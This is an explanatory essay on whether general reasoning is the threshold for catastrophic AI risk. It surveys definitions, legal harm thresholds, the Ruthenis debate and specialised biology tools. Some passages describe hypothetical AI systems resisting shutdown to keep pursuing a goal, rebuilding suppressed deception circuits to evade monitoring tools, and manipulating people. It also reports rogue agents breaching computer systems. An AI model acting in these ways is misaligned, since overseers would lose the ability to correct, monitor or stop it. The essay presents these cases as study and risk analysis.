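# Is general reasoning the point at which AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, and could that point be identified?

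## What the claim says and what its terms mean

AI safety researchers study when an AI system would become able to do catastrophic harm and what its developers would see beforehand. Some think this change comes with general reasoning, the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones that nobody prepared the system for. In their view, a system with one dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software, is a serious but limited problem. They worry far more about a system that can take up chemistry, accounting, persuasion or chip design as needed. Others think the danger begins at a different point, or that there is no single point where it begins. The dispute matters in practice because AI companies and governments now decide in advance which abilities should trigger extra precautions.

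Much of the disagreement is about words. People who seem to be arguing about what AI systems can do often mean different things by "general", or have disasters of different sizes in mind.

### General reasoning and narrow skill

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is the textbook case of narrow skill, meaning high competence in one domain that does not carry over to others. It plans ahead better than the best human players, but every plan it can form is a sequence of legal moves on a Go board. A standard example in the safety literature is a general system with the same goal. Such a system could learn that its opponent is human, that humans play worse when they are tired, that a ringing telephone wakes them, and how to place a call. It could then consider calling the opponent's hotel at three in the morning as a way to win. None of these steps is hard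 in the way Go is. They only require the system to learn some psychology and telephony because both help it reach its goal.

"General" is a comparative term here. A beaver dams streams by instinct, while people learn to build dams, bridges and many other things. Many arguments about dangerous AI start by comparing humans with chimpanzees. But even human generality is uneven. Nearly everyone learns to walk and few learn calculus, though calculus arguably takes less computation.

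The definition of general reasoning is fairly clear, but it is hard to apply to large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, use the term "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. That is a weaker property than general reasoning, since a model may perform many tasks simply because its training covered them. Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, gave the example of a language model solving an equation whose variable is a nonsense word, although that word almost certainly never served as a variable in its training text. Ruthenis counted this as learning, but of an unimpressive kind, because the model fills a blank in a template that training had already built. He thought the models of that time did everything this way, using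 layers of templates as abstract as "do mathematical reasoning", and could not build new ones. He also admitted that a large enough stock of templates looks very much like general reasoning from the outside.

### What general reasoning is not

General reasoning is different from human-level ability, though the two are easily confused because humans are the only undisputed general reasoners. A machine might be able to learn in every domain and still be worse than people at most of them. It might also beat people in many domains without being able to learn a new one. Bengio and colleagues describe current abilities as "jagged" because in early 2026 the leading systems answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. When abilities are this uneven, it is hard to say what counts as "human level".

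The abbreviation AGI, for artificial general intelligence, also causes confusion because it has two meanings here. The essay *AGI doesn't need understanding, intention, or consciousness in order to kill us* defines it by level of performance, as technology that can do any intellectual task a human can. Ruthenis means a system that contains a certain kind of mechanism, even if the mechanism works poorly at first. He can therefore write about a "weak" AGI, which would be nearly a contradiction under the essay's definition.

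A system can also have general reasoning without being able to solve every problem. Cryptographers design hash functions, which turn any input into a short scrambled string, so that nobody can work back from the string to the input. If the design is sound, no mind that fits inside the physical universe will be able to do it. A creature that can learn both navigation and metallurgy still differs from one that can learn neither, even though both would fail to reverse the hash function. Cases like this therefore don't show, as some people conclude, that general intelligence is a myth and that there are only longer and shorter lists of solvable problems.

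Psychologists use "general" in yet another sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Marks in French and English correlated at 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match. A single score that he inferred from all the subjects together correlated with French at 0.88, more closely than English did. Psychologists call this the g-factor, and it describes differences among people. The AI debate is about an ability that all of those pupils had, including the weakest. Researchers have since used similar statistics to look for a general factor in AI models, a single dimension that accounts for most of the differences between them. But a score that ranks models against one another does not by itself show that any of them can learn an unfamiliar domain.

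### How large a harm counts as catastrophic

Some definitions of "catastrophic" contain no number. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, refers to "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people", as quoted in Heath's *Closing the Gap* (2026). *California SB 53* (2025) def
ines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a paper on AI-enabled terrorism for Harvard's Belfer Center, uses nearly the same cut-off. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* he explained that his group took the figures from existing AI laws.

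Lawmakers chose the number 50. An earlier version of California's bill used 100, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, also began at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* shows that New York later lowered its figure to match California's in the text that takes effect in January 2027.

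Arguments about general reasoning usually concern harm far larger than the legal cut-off. An analysis of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, for the California State Assembly quoted a warning about loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Ruthenis expects AGI to kill everyone unless its makers first solve alignment, the problem of getting a system to want what they want it to want. Extinction would involve about eight orders of magnitude more people than the legal cut-off of 50. In 2017 the NotPetya malware did billions of dollars of damage without any AI, so it is hard to maintain that a catastrophe at the legal cut-off requires general reasoning. Whether extinction requires it is an open question. The word "catastrophic" also covers humans permanently losing control over their future, which a death count would miss if nobody died.

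### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with the help of an AI system. Loss of control is harm from a system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and that they cannot stop or correct. SB 53's list of qualifying incidents includes both. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon is usually misuse, and a model that evades the control of its developer or user is a loss of control. The list also includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. These could be misuse or loss of control, since a criminal may have started the system and left it unattended, or the system may have acted without anyone asking it to.

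Recent events have made the second possibility less abstract. According to the Harvard Gazette, "rogue" agents developed by Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI broke into hundreds of computer systems belonging to companies and governments in Australia and the United States during 2026. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions on a computer by itself. The description "rogue" meets half of the definition of loss of control. The other half is that nobody can stop the system, which a breach alone does not establish.

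The distinction matters because the two kinds of harm require different things of the AI. A terrorist already has a goal, some patience and the ability to act physically, so he needs the model only for expertise he lacks. A system that escapes control needs its own goal and persistence, along with whatever skills the situation turns out to require.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous at a certain point has to specify that point. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. For example, American aviation regulators hold that a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung,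 2024) suggests that a risk threshold for AI might limit how much a system may raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds because nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably, and testing what a model can do is at least easier. They recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and set the capability threshold with that in mind. Researchers are still working on the risk estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, to help people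 make decisions about cyberattacks.

Capability is only a proxy for risk. How much harm an ability does also depends on how many people want to abuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Open-weight models are the clearest example. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Casper puts the cost of retraining such a model to remove its safeguards or sharpen its harmful abilities at a few thousand dollars at most. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats an open-weight model as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a model that stays behind a company's own controls. Even if someone identified the exact moment at which a system began to reason generally, that would be a capability threshold, and how much danger began there would still depend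 on who had the system and what safeguards and defenses were in place.

### Three versions of the claim

"General reasoning is the point at which AI becomes catastrophically dangerous" could mean any of the following.

1. General reasoning is necessary for catastrophe: a system without it cannot cause one or enable one.
2. General reasoning is sufficient for catastrophe: a system that has it is already capable of causing one, with no special training in weapons and no further ingredient.
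3. General reasoning is the best indicator to monitor: whatever ends up doing the harm, measuring general reasoning gives better warning than measuring anything else.

A person can hold the first without the other two. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay against AI doom, argues that an agent would have to be close to the best in all the relevant areas to conquer the world, and thinks such an agent very unlikely. Someone who agrees that conquest requires broad ability may still doubt that broad ability is enough, since the agent might have no lasting goal and no access to money or machines. They may then prefer to monitor goals and access.

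A biosecurity specialist could accept the second version and reject the first. He might be sure that a general reasoner could learn enough virology to help start a pandemic, but expect a specialised biological model, useless for anything else, to offer the same help years earlier. He would therefore prefer virology tests to general ones.

In his interview, Casper uses the third version without relying on the other two. He observes that open-weight models stay about six months behind closed ones in general capability, and infers that an open-weight model might match the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. The danger he has in mind is hacking, and he uses the general trend to estimate its timing. His forecast would work just as well if general reasoning had no special role in cyberattacks but improved on the same schedule as hacking skills.

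Ruthenis believes that generality is all-or-nothing and that systems without it lack truly transformative abilities, so he accepts something close to the first version. He also accepts the second, but with a delay, because a weak AGI might need time before it could overpower anyone. He thinks people could examine a weak AGI and fail to recognise it, so on his account outside tests are a poor way to find the line, even though the line is sharp.

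Each version of the claim must also specify a harm. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* accepts the first version for loss of control but rejects it for misuse, arguing that narrow expertise in biology or hacking is enough for disaster. Whether the line is sharp is a separate question. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, but they say in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that their concerns do not depend on whether progress is fast or slow. Their best guess is that machine intelligence has threshold effects, but they call this "ultimately just a guess".

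### Four positions

- General reasoning is the dangerous step, because a system that has it can acquire whichever dangerous skill it still lacks.
- Dangerous skills arrive separately and can each do catastrophic harm, so developers should watch biology, hacking and the rest one by one.
- Planning and autonomy matter more than reasoning alone, since a system has to pursue something over time before its intelligence threatens anyone, and *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* accordingly treats "purposefulness" as an axis of its own.
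- No single line exists, or, as one researcher put it in the comments on *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment*, there is "no such binary intelligence property left for us to unlock".

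## The case that general reasoning is the dangerous step

The argument starts from the difference between humans and chimpanzees and ends with a machine that nobody can switch off. Yudkowsky and Soares are its best-known defenders. Ruthenis reaches a similar conclusion in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, but adds the stronger premise that a system either has general reasoning or lacks it entirely. Most of the argument does not depend on that premise.

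### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains roughly three times as large. Yet only humans build ships, prove theorems and land probes on Mars. Evolution cannot have given humans a separate instinct for each of these tasks, because their ancestors never performed them. People who hold this view infer that the tasks share underlying cognitive work. They think humans got better at that work, and therefore at a huge number of tasks at once, through some mixture of new mental algorithms, improvements to old ones and a bigger brain, though nobody claims to know the exact mixture.

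Tasks this different may rely on the same mental work, though that isn't obvious. An ancient Greek would have seen little in common between captaining a ship and forging a blade, and a man who had learned to fight with a spear still had to learn the sword and shield. Someone who knows a little neuroscience might notice that all of these involve breaking a long task into chunks, which may be the job of the cerebral cortex, and correcting movements as they happen, which may be the job of the cerebellum. A species with a better cortex and cerebellum would then be better at all of them. Proponents admit that this account is heavily simplified. They also argue that, since learning about the brain reveals shared work that people had overlooked, there is probably more still undiscovered. This inference is shakier, because neuroscientists could just as well find more specialised circuits.

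*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, whose author disclaims any expertise, suggests that humans may differ in kind from other animals. The author knows of no general pattern in which cleverer animals dominate less clever ones. If dominance rose smoothly with intelligence, chimpanzees ought to be safer from lions and leopards, which kill them fairly often.

The main rival explanation is culture. cfoster0, a commenter on Ruthenis's post, argued that humans once understood nature no better than other species did, until language let them pool what they had learned and pass it on, so that knowledge accumulated over thousands of years. Another commenter cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose book *The Secret of Our Success* attributes human achievement largely to accumulated culture. According to Henrich, chimpanzees even beat people on some tests of working memory. If that is right,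 the gap between the species lies mostly in what human minds contain, and that content can accumulate gradually in a machine as well as in a civilisation.

Ruthenis replied that culture and general reasoning are not competing explanations, because a species can't have culture without general reasoning. An animal learns that a new fruit exists and whether it is good at the same moment, by tasting it, whereas a person can work out how to play an unfamiliar game well just from hearing the rules. A mind that could only learn from reward would have no use for a concept that someone only described to it. cfoster0 answered that animals also learn by watching others and form abstract models of their surroundings, and that a theory with culture alone is simpler than one with culture plus an extra property. Ruthenis thought that only mathematical models and experiments could take the discussion further.

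Even if the culture explanation is correct, the species comparison gives some support for using general reasoning as an indicator. When tasks require some of the same underlying work, a system that improves at many of them is probably improving at others that nobody has tested. The comparison is not yet evidence about harm.

### How a Go player comes to make a phone call

The step towards harm comes from planning. AlphaGo and a general system can both aim for a winning position on the board and differ only in which parts of the world they can use to reach it.

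The final position in a real game of Go depends on both players' moves, and the opponent's moves depend on his professional pride, the prize money, the car that brought him to the venue, and how well he slept. AlphaGo can influence these causes only through its own moves. A general system could look for other ways to intervene, such as phoning the opponent late at night to disturb his sleep.

Such a plan fails if the system lacks any of the knowledge it requires. Here, the system must know that people sleep and also be able to call the opponent. This is why proponents worry more about breadth than about great skill in any one field. A system that learns a new domain can make plans within it and also find new ways to reach goals in other domains.

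Developers could contain AlphaGo by checking its moves, because it has no other way to affect anything. They would find it much harder to list in advance every route open to a system that can learn how telephones work in order to win a board game. The example therefore lends some support to the claim that general reasoning is necessary for loss of control, because a system that escapes its developers will have to deal with computers, people, money and any other obstacles. It lends much less support to the same claim about misuse, because a human attacker who wanted to ruin the Go player's sleep could make the call himself.

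### Blue cars and red cars

Proponents argue that the skills an AI needs to do good things would also let it do bad ones. They compare an AI that knows how to do only good things to a robotic driver that can handle blue cars but not red ones. Steering, braking and reading the road are the same in both, so the designers would have to add a special feature to stop the system from driving red cars. If that feature failed, the system would be fully able to drive them. Ruthenis applies the comparison to AI and doesn't believe that developers could remove a system's ability to deceive and plot while keeping its ability to engineer nanotechnology.

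The cars are an easy case, as the people who use the analogy acknowledge. At the other extreme, playing tic-tac-toe plainly doesn't require a mind as general as a human's. Some people seriously predicted that superhuman Go would require general AI, but AlphaGo played at that level without it. The question is therefore how much a designer would have to change a system that has one particular ability before it could have another.

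Several serious proposals depend on the answer. One is an "oracle", a system that only makes predictions and can't easily be turned into an agent. Another is a system that writes plans for people to carry out, in the hope that planning requires less dangerous thinking than acting. A third is a superb engineer that knows little about human psychology. People who see general reasoning as the dangerous step can accept that a system might fit this last description today, but they doubt it would stay ignorant of psychology once that knowledge became useful to it.

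Ruthenis rejects all such proposals, using mathematics, seemingly the safest specialism, as his example. Objects in one branch of mathematics behave very differently from those in another. To invent a new branch, a system must grasp unfamiliar abstractions and learn to work with them. In his view, any system that can do this also has the abilities it needs to invent deception, and one that can't is of little use for research. Engineering is riskier, because an engineering system also needs detailed knowledge of the physical world.

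A commenter offered humans as a counterexample. Mathematicians score higher on average than other people on measures of autistic traits, and classic tests for autism ask whether someone can infer another person's false belief. It therefore seems possible to be great at mathematics but weak at something deception requires. Ruthenis replied that autistic people can reason about deception as well as anyone when they do it explicitly. He guessed that they lack the automatic social skill most people pick up without trying, which no human can install by editing their own instincts. He expects an advanced AI to have more control over its own mind.

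This reply concedes that a general reasoner can have a lasting weakness in one area, so long as it cannot rewrite itself. Whether a system could have the useful abilities without the harmful ones would then depend partly on how much access it has to its own workings, which its developers might control.

The car analogy is the strongest support for the claim that general reasoning is sufficient to make AI catastrophically dangerous. If the abilities are close together, a system can become capable of using weapons or manipulation without being trained in either. The analogy also supports using general reasoning as an indicator, since progress in harmless work would then warn of progress in harmful work. But a narrow program became superhuman at Go without general reasoning, which is evidence that general reasoning isn't necessary for danger, and nothing in the argument guarantees that every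 dangerous domain is different from Go.

### Obstacles and off-switches

The final position on the board also depends on the computers that AlphaGo runs on and the people who programmed them. A general system that surveyed everything affecting that position would find both the computers and the programmers. The system would lose if somebody turned its computers off halfway through the game, so winning requires keeping them running.

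A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown if shutdown would leave the goal unmet, even if the system has no fear of death. Similarly, a parent who didn't care about their own life would still fight off an attacker, because a dead parent can't protect a child. The system need not preserve itself if a successor would pursue the same goal and be strong enough to achieve it.

If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), another page that accompanies the Yudkowsky and Soares book, predicts that powerful AIs will stubbornly pursue goals of their own because stubbornness is useful in a wide range of tasks. Humans, on this account, evolved goals for the same reason. Ruthenis goes further and treats goal-directedness as part of general reasoning. He argues that every step of such reasoning aims at some outcome, so a reasoner without an objective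 would be like a search engine with an empty search box. He adds that the objective need not be fixed, since a general reasoner can apply its ability to any goal.

That addition weakens the conclusion about off-switches. A system that holds a goal only while answering one question is goal-directed in his sense, but it has little reason to resist a shutdown next week. To have such a reason, it needs a lasting goal and an understanding of its own situation. Researchers call this understanding strategic awareness, and it might develop separately.

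The same flexibility would let a system get around restrictions on its internal workings. Suppose developers find and suppress the part of a model that handles deception. A model with a fixed set of parts would then stay honest, at least in that respect, but Ruthenis expects a general reasoner to build a new part that does the same job indirectly. Tools that monitor the original part for activity would miss the replacement. This supports the claim that general reasoning is enough to make AI catastrophically dangerous, but only for a system that already has a reason to work around its restrictions.

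### All or nothing

The argument so far allows for general reasoning to come in degrees. Ruthenis thinks there is a sharp line instead, and he begins with two analogies to show that this is less strange than it sounds.

Ruthenis draws one analogy from the theory of computation. A system is Turing-complete if, given enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. An ordinary programmable computer qualifies, apart from its finite memory, but a simple pocket calculator does not, and adding a few buttons would not change that. Ruthenis takes this to show that some important abilities are either present or absent. The other analogy is probability theory. A few reasonable requirements for weighing evidence determine the rules of probability, so anyone who reasons correctly from limited information follows the same rules. Ruthenis takes this to show that there may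 be only one correct way to do something.

He then applies both to minds. People cope with complicated things by grouping their parts into a new object and reasoning about that instead. A long series of chess moves becomes a strategy, and a crowd of traders becomes a market. The new object has its own rules, just as storytelling has rules that have little to do with grammar. People can learn the new rules, group those objects in turn, and keep going. Ruthenis thinks humans could in principle model any system this way, although they may need pen and paper. He argues that any capable agent needs the same ability because the world is too large to fit inside its mind. The agent has to summarise, and it can't know beforehand what the next level of summary will look like.

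Besides building abstractions, a system must be able to use each new one immediately for planning. Someone who had forgotten tic-tac-toe, and was given the rules an hour before playing against a machine that moves at random, would expect to win comfortably. They might play some games in their head, but first they would see from the rules that the centre square is worth having, although nobody had ever rewarded them for taking it. Ruthenis calls this kind of analysis general intelligence. Once an AI can do it, he expects the AI to improve through its own thinking instead of waiting for developers to train it further, and its abilities to jump.

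Ruthenis treats general reasoning as necessary because he thinks systems below the line cannot produce new abstractions at all. There are two reasons to doubt his thesis even before looking at evidence about AI. His analogies show that some properties are all-or-nothing, but not that reasoning is one of them. And the claim that humans can model anything is hard to test. A commenter asked how anyone would know if it were false, since people might not notice the things they can't conceive of. Ruthenis's best evidence is that humans always seem able to work out what other animals are doing and why. If minds were only bundles of special tricks, he says, people should sometimes watch an octopus succeed at something and never be able to understand how.

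### Why a weak general system would be hard to recognise

The jump need not be immediate. *Homo sapiens* spent thousands of years hunting and gathering with a modern-sized brain before anyone built a city. Ruthenis says that when general reasoning first forms in an AI, it may have little computing power, the rest of the system may seldom use it, and older habits may override it. The system would still do nearly everything using the many ready-made methods it had learned in training.

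This would mislead the people studying it. Safety techniques that worked on those ready-made methods would pass every test, because the general part would be doing almost nothing. Developers would then rely on the same techniques after the general part had taken over.

A test for general reasoning might solve the problem, and Ruthenis considers one in his discussion with a second commenter. The test would train a model on everything humans knew up to some date and check whether it can make the discoveries that came later. If the interval is short, success proves little, because a discovery might only require combining a fact from physics with one from biology. A model that has read everything can do that without a new idea, even if no human knew enough of both fields. If the interval runs from 1940 to 2020, success would prove a great deal, but failure wouldn't rule out general reasoning,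 since most humans are general reasoners and would also fail. Only a genius-level model could pass, and he thinks such a model would already threaten extinction. A suitable interval may exist between these extremes, but he didn't know how to find it.

He later sketched a better version, which leads the model through many small discoveries in an obscure branch of mathematics with no practical applications. Each discovery is within reach of an ordinary reasoner, but only a model that can build on its own earlier results should get to the end. He was answering a commenter who had proposed a broader set of tasks, including invented games, new mathematical structures and fresh problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils.

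A general reasoning model from OpenAI has since won gold in that contest and in the equivalent programming contest, according to an observer quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025). Vladimir Nesov commented on the essay that it would no longer be possible to rule out general intelligence in language models of roughly the current size, although he thought their inability to keep learning after training still disqualified them. Another commenter, Ruthenis, was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI. He had spent months using the best models for mathematics and programming and found them weaker than he had expected, particularly in "actual understanding".

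People who disagree this much about the same models don't have a usable test for general reasoning. The all-or-nothing thesis therefore supports the claim that general reasoning is necessary for catastrophic danger, but makes it less useful as an indicator of that danger. Ruthenis would instead look inside the model with tools that could detect general reasoning as it forms during training, but nobody had such tools when he wrote.

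### Has AI already crossed the line?

cfoster0 used Ruthenis's own analogy against him. Turing-completeness is an extremely low bar. A simple rule for recolouring a row of black and white cells, known as Rule 110, clears it. It is also the last bar of its kind, since a bigger computer is faster but not more universal. If minds are similar, the neural networks of 1995 may already have been general in the relevant sense, and everything since has come from more memory, better methods and accumulated knowledge. Researchers would then have been studying general systems for decades, and could go on learning from their mistakes.

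Ruthenis answered that a general method simple enough for a 1995 network to learn would also be simple enough for people to have written by hand. Programmers would use it for everything from sorting lists to recognising images, and they don't. In his view, general reasoning only becomes useful on top of a large body of knowledge, so the threshold must be high. cfoster0 replied that a method can be universal and still be too slow to be useful without that knowledge, in which case most of the usefulness comes from the knowledge. His example was AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using every model a computer could represent. Researchers have built limited versions of it, and he knew of no large improvement in performance from them.

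A newer form of this objection is based on existing AI products rather than theory. The novelist Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, holds that "generality has been achieved", though nobody will ever identify when. He reasons that developers trained AlphaGo and its predecessors for one purpose each, whereas language models turned out to be useful for almost anything. If Sloan means the same thing by generality as Yudkowsky and Ruthenis do, the absence of a catastrophe so far counts against the claim that general reasoning is sufficient to make AI catastrophically dangerous. They would say that he doesn't, because usefulness across many tasks falls short of general reasoning.

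cfoster0 also pointed to a pattern in the history of AI. People once thought that logic, planning, strategic games, language and art each required some core of generality. Engineers then found ways to build each ability separately, like any other technology. Why expect the remaining ones to be different? Ruthenis's answer, at least for language, was that the machines had not really acquired the ability. He thought that language models only appear to communicate and that their output is closer to reflex. This protects the thesis, but the cost is high. If no performance short of world-changing science counts as evidence of general reasoning, then no performance short of that can count against Ruthenis either.

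### Sharp lines and smooth curves

The second commenter accepted that universality is a yes-or-no property but denied that anything dramatic follows. A system becomes universal when something that grows gradually, such as the complexity of the methods it has learned, passes a certain level. Its abilities should be nearly the same just below that level and just above it.

Ruthenis replied that crossing the line starts a feedback loop. A system that can build on its own abstractions no longer needs outside correction to enter a new field, so each advance helps produce the next. The commenter agreed that such a loop could exist but pointed out that there would already be others, since AI already helps people do AI research, which produces better AI. He asked why the new loop should be so much more powerful. Ruthenis answered that thinking is faster than experimenting, and that existing data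 may contain the answers to many open questions. He cited the AI programs that predict how proteins fold better than any method people had devised by hand. Those programs are narrow, though, which makes them an awkward example for an argument about general reasoning.

Another commenter proposed a compromise based on the infinite geometric series *a* + *ar* + *ar*² + ⋯. For *r* between 0 and 1, the total is *a*/(1 − *r*), which is 2*a* when *r* is 0.5, 5*a* when *r* is 0.8, and 10*a* when *r* is 0.9. When *r* reaches 1, there is no finite total. A steady increase in *r* thus brings growing returns and then a sudden runaway, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If *r* stands for how much each thought helps a system have further useful thoughts, there is a sharp threshold at 1, but observers would see the returns climbing beforehand, which would give them some of the warning that Ruthenis thinks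 people won't get.

One commenter objected to this style of argument, comparing it to a Jenga tower in which each block rests on another. If ten independent claims are each 90% likely, the chance that all of them are right is only about 35%. Ruthenis thought that many of his claims didn't depend on the others, and he planned to collect psychological experiments to support them.

### Humans are general reasoners too

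Nearly all humans have general reasoning by Ruthenis's definition, but almost none could take over the world. The second commenter asked why an AI with general reasoning should be different.

Ruthenis answered that human reasoning is confined to a brain of fixed size and can't rewrite the instincts around it. An AI, he argued, has no such natural stopping point, and its developers, unaware that anything had changed, would keep training it past the human level. The commenter replied that current models can't give themselves more computing power or retrain themselves either, and suggested that developers could increase both slowly and watch what happened. Ruthenis accepted that this might work in principle, but he considered even a mildly superhuman system too manipulative to experiment on safely. The commenter doubted that such a system could clearly defeat humanity, since it might not have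 enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies of itself.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, criticises the comparison that often lies behind this worry, that AI will be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. Vinding argues that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they can't think abstractly at all. Humans can, and their sciences of mind are mature enough for them to understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. The leap into abstract thought happens once, and humans have already made it. Ruthenis's thesis leads to the same conclusion, because if generality is all-or-nothing, no AI can be more general than a person.

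So the danger has to come from something besides generality, such as speed, numbers or quality of thought. An AI could far outstrip people by running much faster and spreading over many computers that share information more quickly than humans can talk, even if its reasoning were no deeper than theirs. *If Anyone Builds It* mostly avoids the term "artificial general intelligence" and says that whether ChatGPT is generally intelligent depends on what one means. The systems it warns about have whatever separates humans from chimpanzees and are also clearly better at solving problems than the smartest individual humans. It adds that an AI need not be vastly superhuman to cause extinction. On this version of the argument, general reasoning is part of what causes the catastrophe but is not enough by itself.

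### Catastrophe without general reasoning

Ruthenis dismissed language models as a path to AGI in a 2025 comment on Zvi's essay. In the same comment, he gave about a 20% chance that they would transform the world, set off runaway technological progress or kill everyone without being general intelligences. He asked readers to imagine an immense flowchart that lists what a general reasoner would do in every situation. The flowchart would contain no general reasoning, but if it were large enough, it could copy a general reasoner's behaviour well enough to be lethal. He thought the necessary size was probably out of reach, but he was not sure.

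Under his definition, general reasoning is not strictly necessary even for extinction, because a good enough imitation would suffice. He thought the distinction largely shouldn't affect policy, but that it still mattered for forecasting, since an imitation might never show the sudden jump in ability that he expects from general reasoning.

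## The case for watching dangerous skills one by one

People can agree that general reasoning would be dangerous and still think developers should watch for specific dangerous skills before it arrives. Transformer writes that "a toddler with a gun can still be deadly." An expert who wants to make a new biological weapon needs a model that is very good at biology, but doesn't need it to be good at unrelated tasks such as accounting. Damaging cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either, nor does helping an amateur build a dirty bomb, an explosive that scatters radioactive material.

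Transformer also predicts that if AI abilities stay as uneven as they have been, the first AI to threaten a whole society will be superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. The evidence is mixed. According to the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, the most striking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview were in hacking, but the model is general-purpose and far from mediocre elsewhere.

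Transformer concedes that loss of control depends on AGI, since no person is there to supply what the system lacks. When an expert misuses a biology model to cause a catastrophe, the expert supplies the general reasoning.

So a narrow model is enough for misuse only if its one skill is the one that an otherwise capable person lacks. Biology is a good field for testing this, because biologists use AI models that do almost nothing but biology.

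### What specialised biology models can do

Developers train these models mainly on biological data such as protein structures or DNA sequences. RFdiffusion3, which the University of Washington released in December 2025, designs proteins in full atomic detail. It is open source and about ten times faster than its predecessor. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, predicts the effects of genetic changes and helps researchers design DNA on the scale of a whole genome. Neither model is useful for general language tasks such as writing an email.

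Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, says that AI models that speed up work on drugs and vaccines could also help someone develop a new pathogen. RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological tools for the index. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they rated 13 of the tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning that someone should review them case by case. Several of the Red tools have functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

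About half of the leading tools therefore raised some concern, although none of them is a general reasoner. But a Red rating is a judgement about how people could misuse a tool, and nobody has demonstrated the misuse. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains why a demonstration is unlikely. Testers would have to design a new virus and check how virulent it was, which would probably be too dangerous and expensive. GovAI suggests that governments instead survey the scientific literature regularly for evidence of dangerous abilities. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is building an observatory to assess new tools as they appear.

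Some evidence also suggests that the tools are weaker than their ratings imply. Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, lists the inability to extrapolate beyond training data among the field's main constraints. NTI found the same problem a few months later, particularly when models predict the effects of mutations in viruses. Several tools were rated Red partly because of a similar function, which they may perform poorly.

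Biology gives some support to the idea that specialist models will arrive before generalist ones. According to NTI, purpose-built tools still beat large biological models on specific tasks. In one comparison, general-purpose DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting how active a gene would be, though further training might close the gap. The advantage is less clear for language models. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a version built for biology and drug discovery, but it beat the general GPT-5.4 on only six of the eleven tasks in a biology benchmark.

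### How much the user still has to know

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reports in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that users of these tools often have to choose a suitable tool, prepare its inputs correctly, write scripts, interpret technical outputs and get several tools to work together. Anyone who can do all this already knows a good deal of both biology and computing.

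A design on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it, and NTI considers the gap between computation and physical laboratory work a significant constraint. A trial of AI models from mid-2025 found no statistically significant benefit for novices doing hands-on laboratory work. Automation may narrow the gap. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory in a collaboration with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. But experts told NTI that such laboratories can automate only particular procedures and can't yet handle the range of tasks a human researcher does.

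*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the evidence at the time did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. That conclusion is now nearly two years old and is weak evidence about current models. The paper's advice on method is still more useful. It recommended studying the whole chain of steps, including materials, skills and laboratories, and paying attention to models built specifically for biology.

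General AI agents could make biological tools easier to use without advancing biology. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents based on language models and found that they could take the first steps in using such tools. The researchers thought this could lower the expertise a user needs. Choosing and starting a tool is still far from producing a working design, and the researchers called for further tests of whether agents can design things with the tools.

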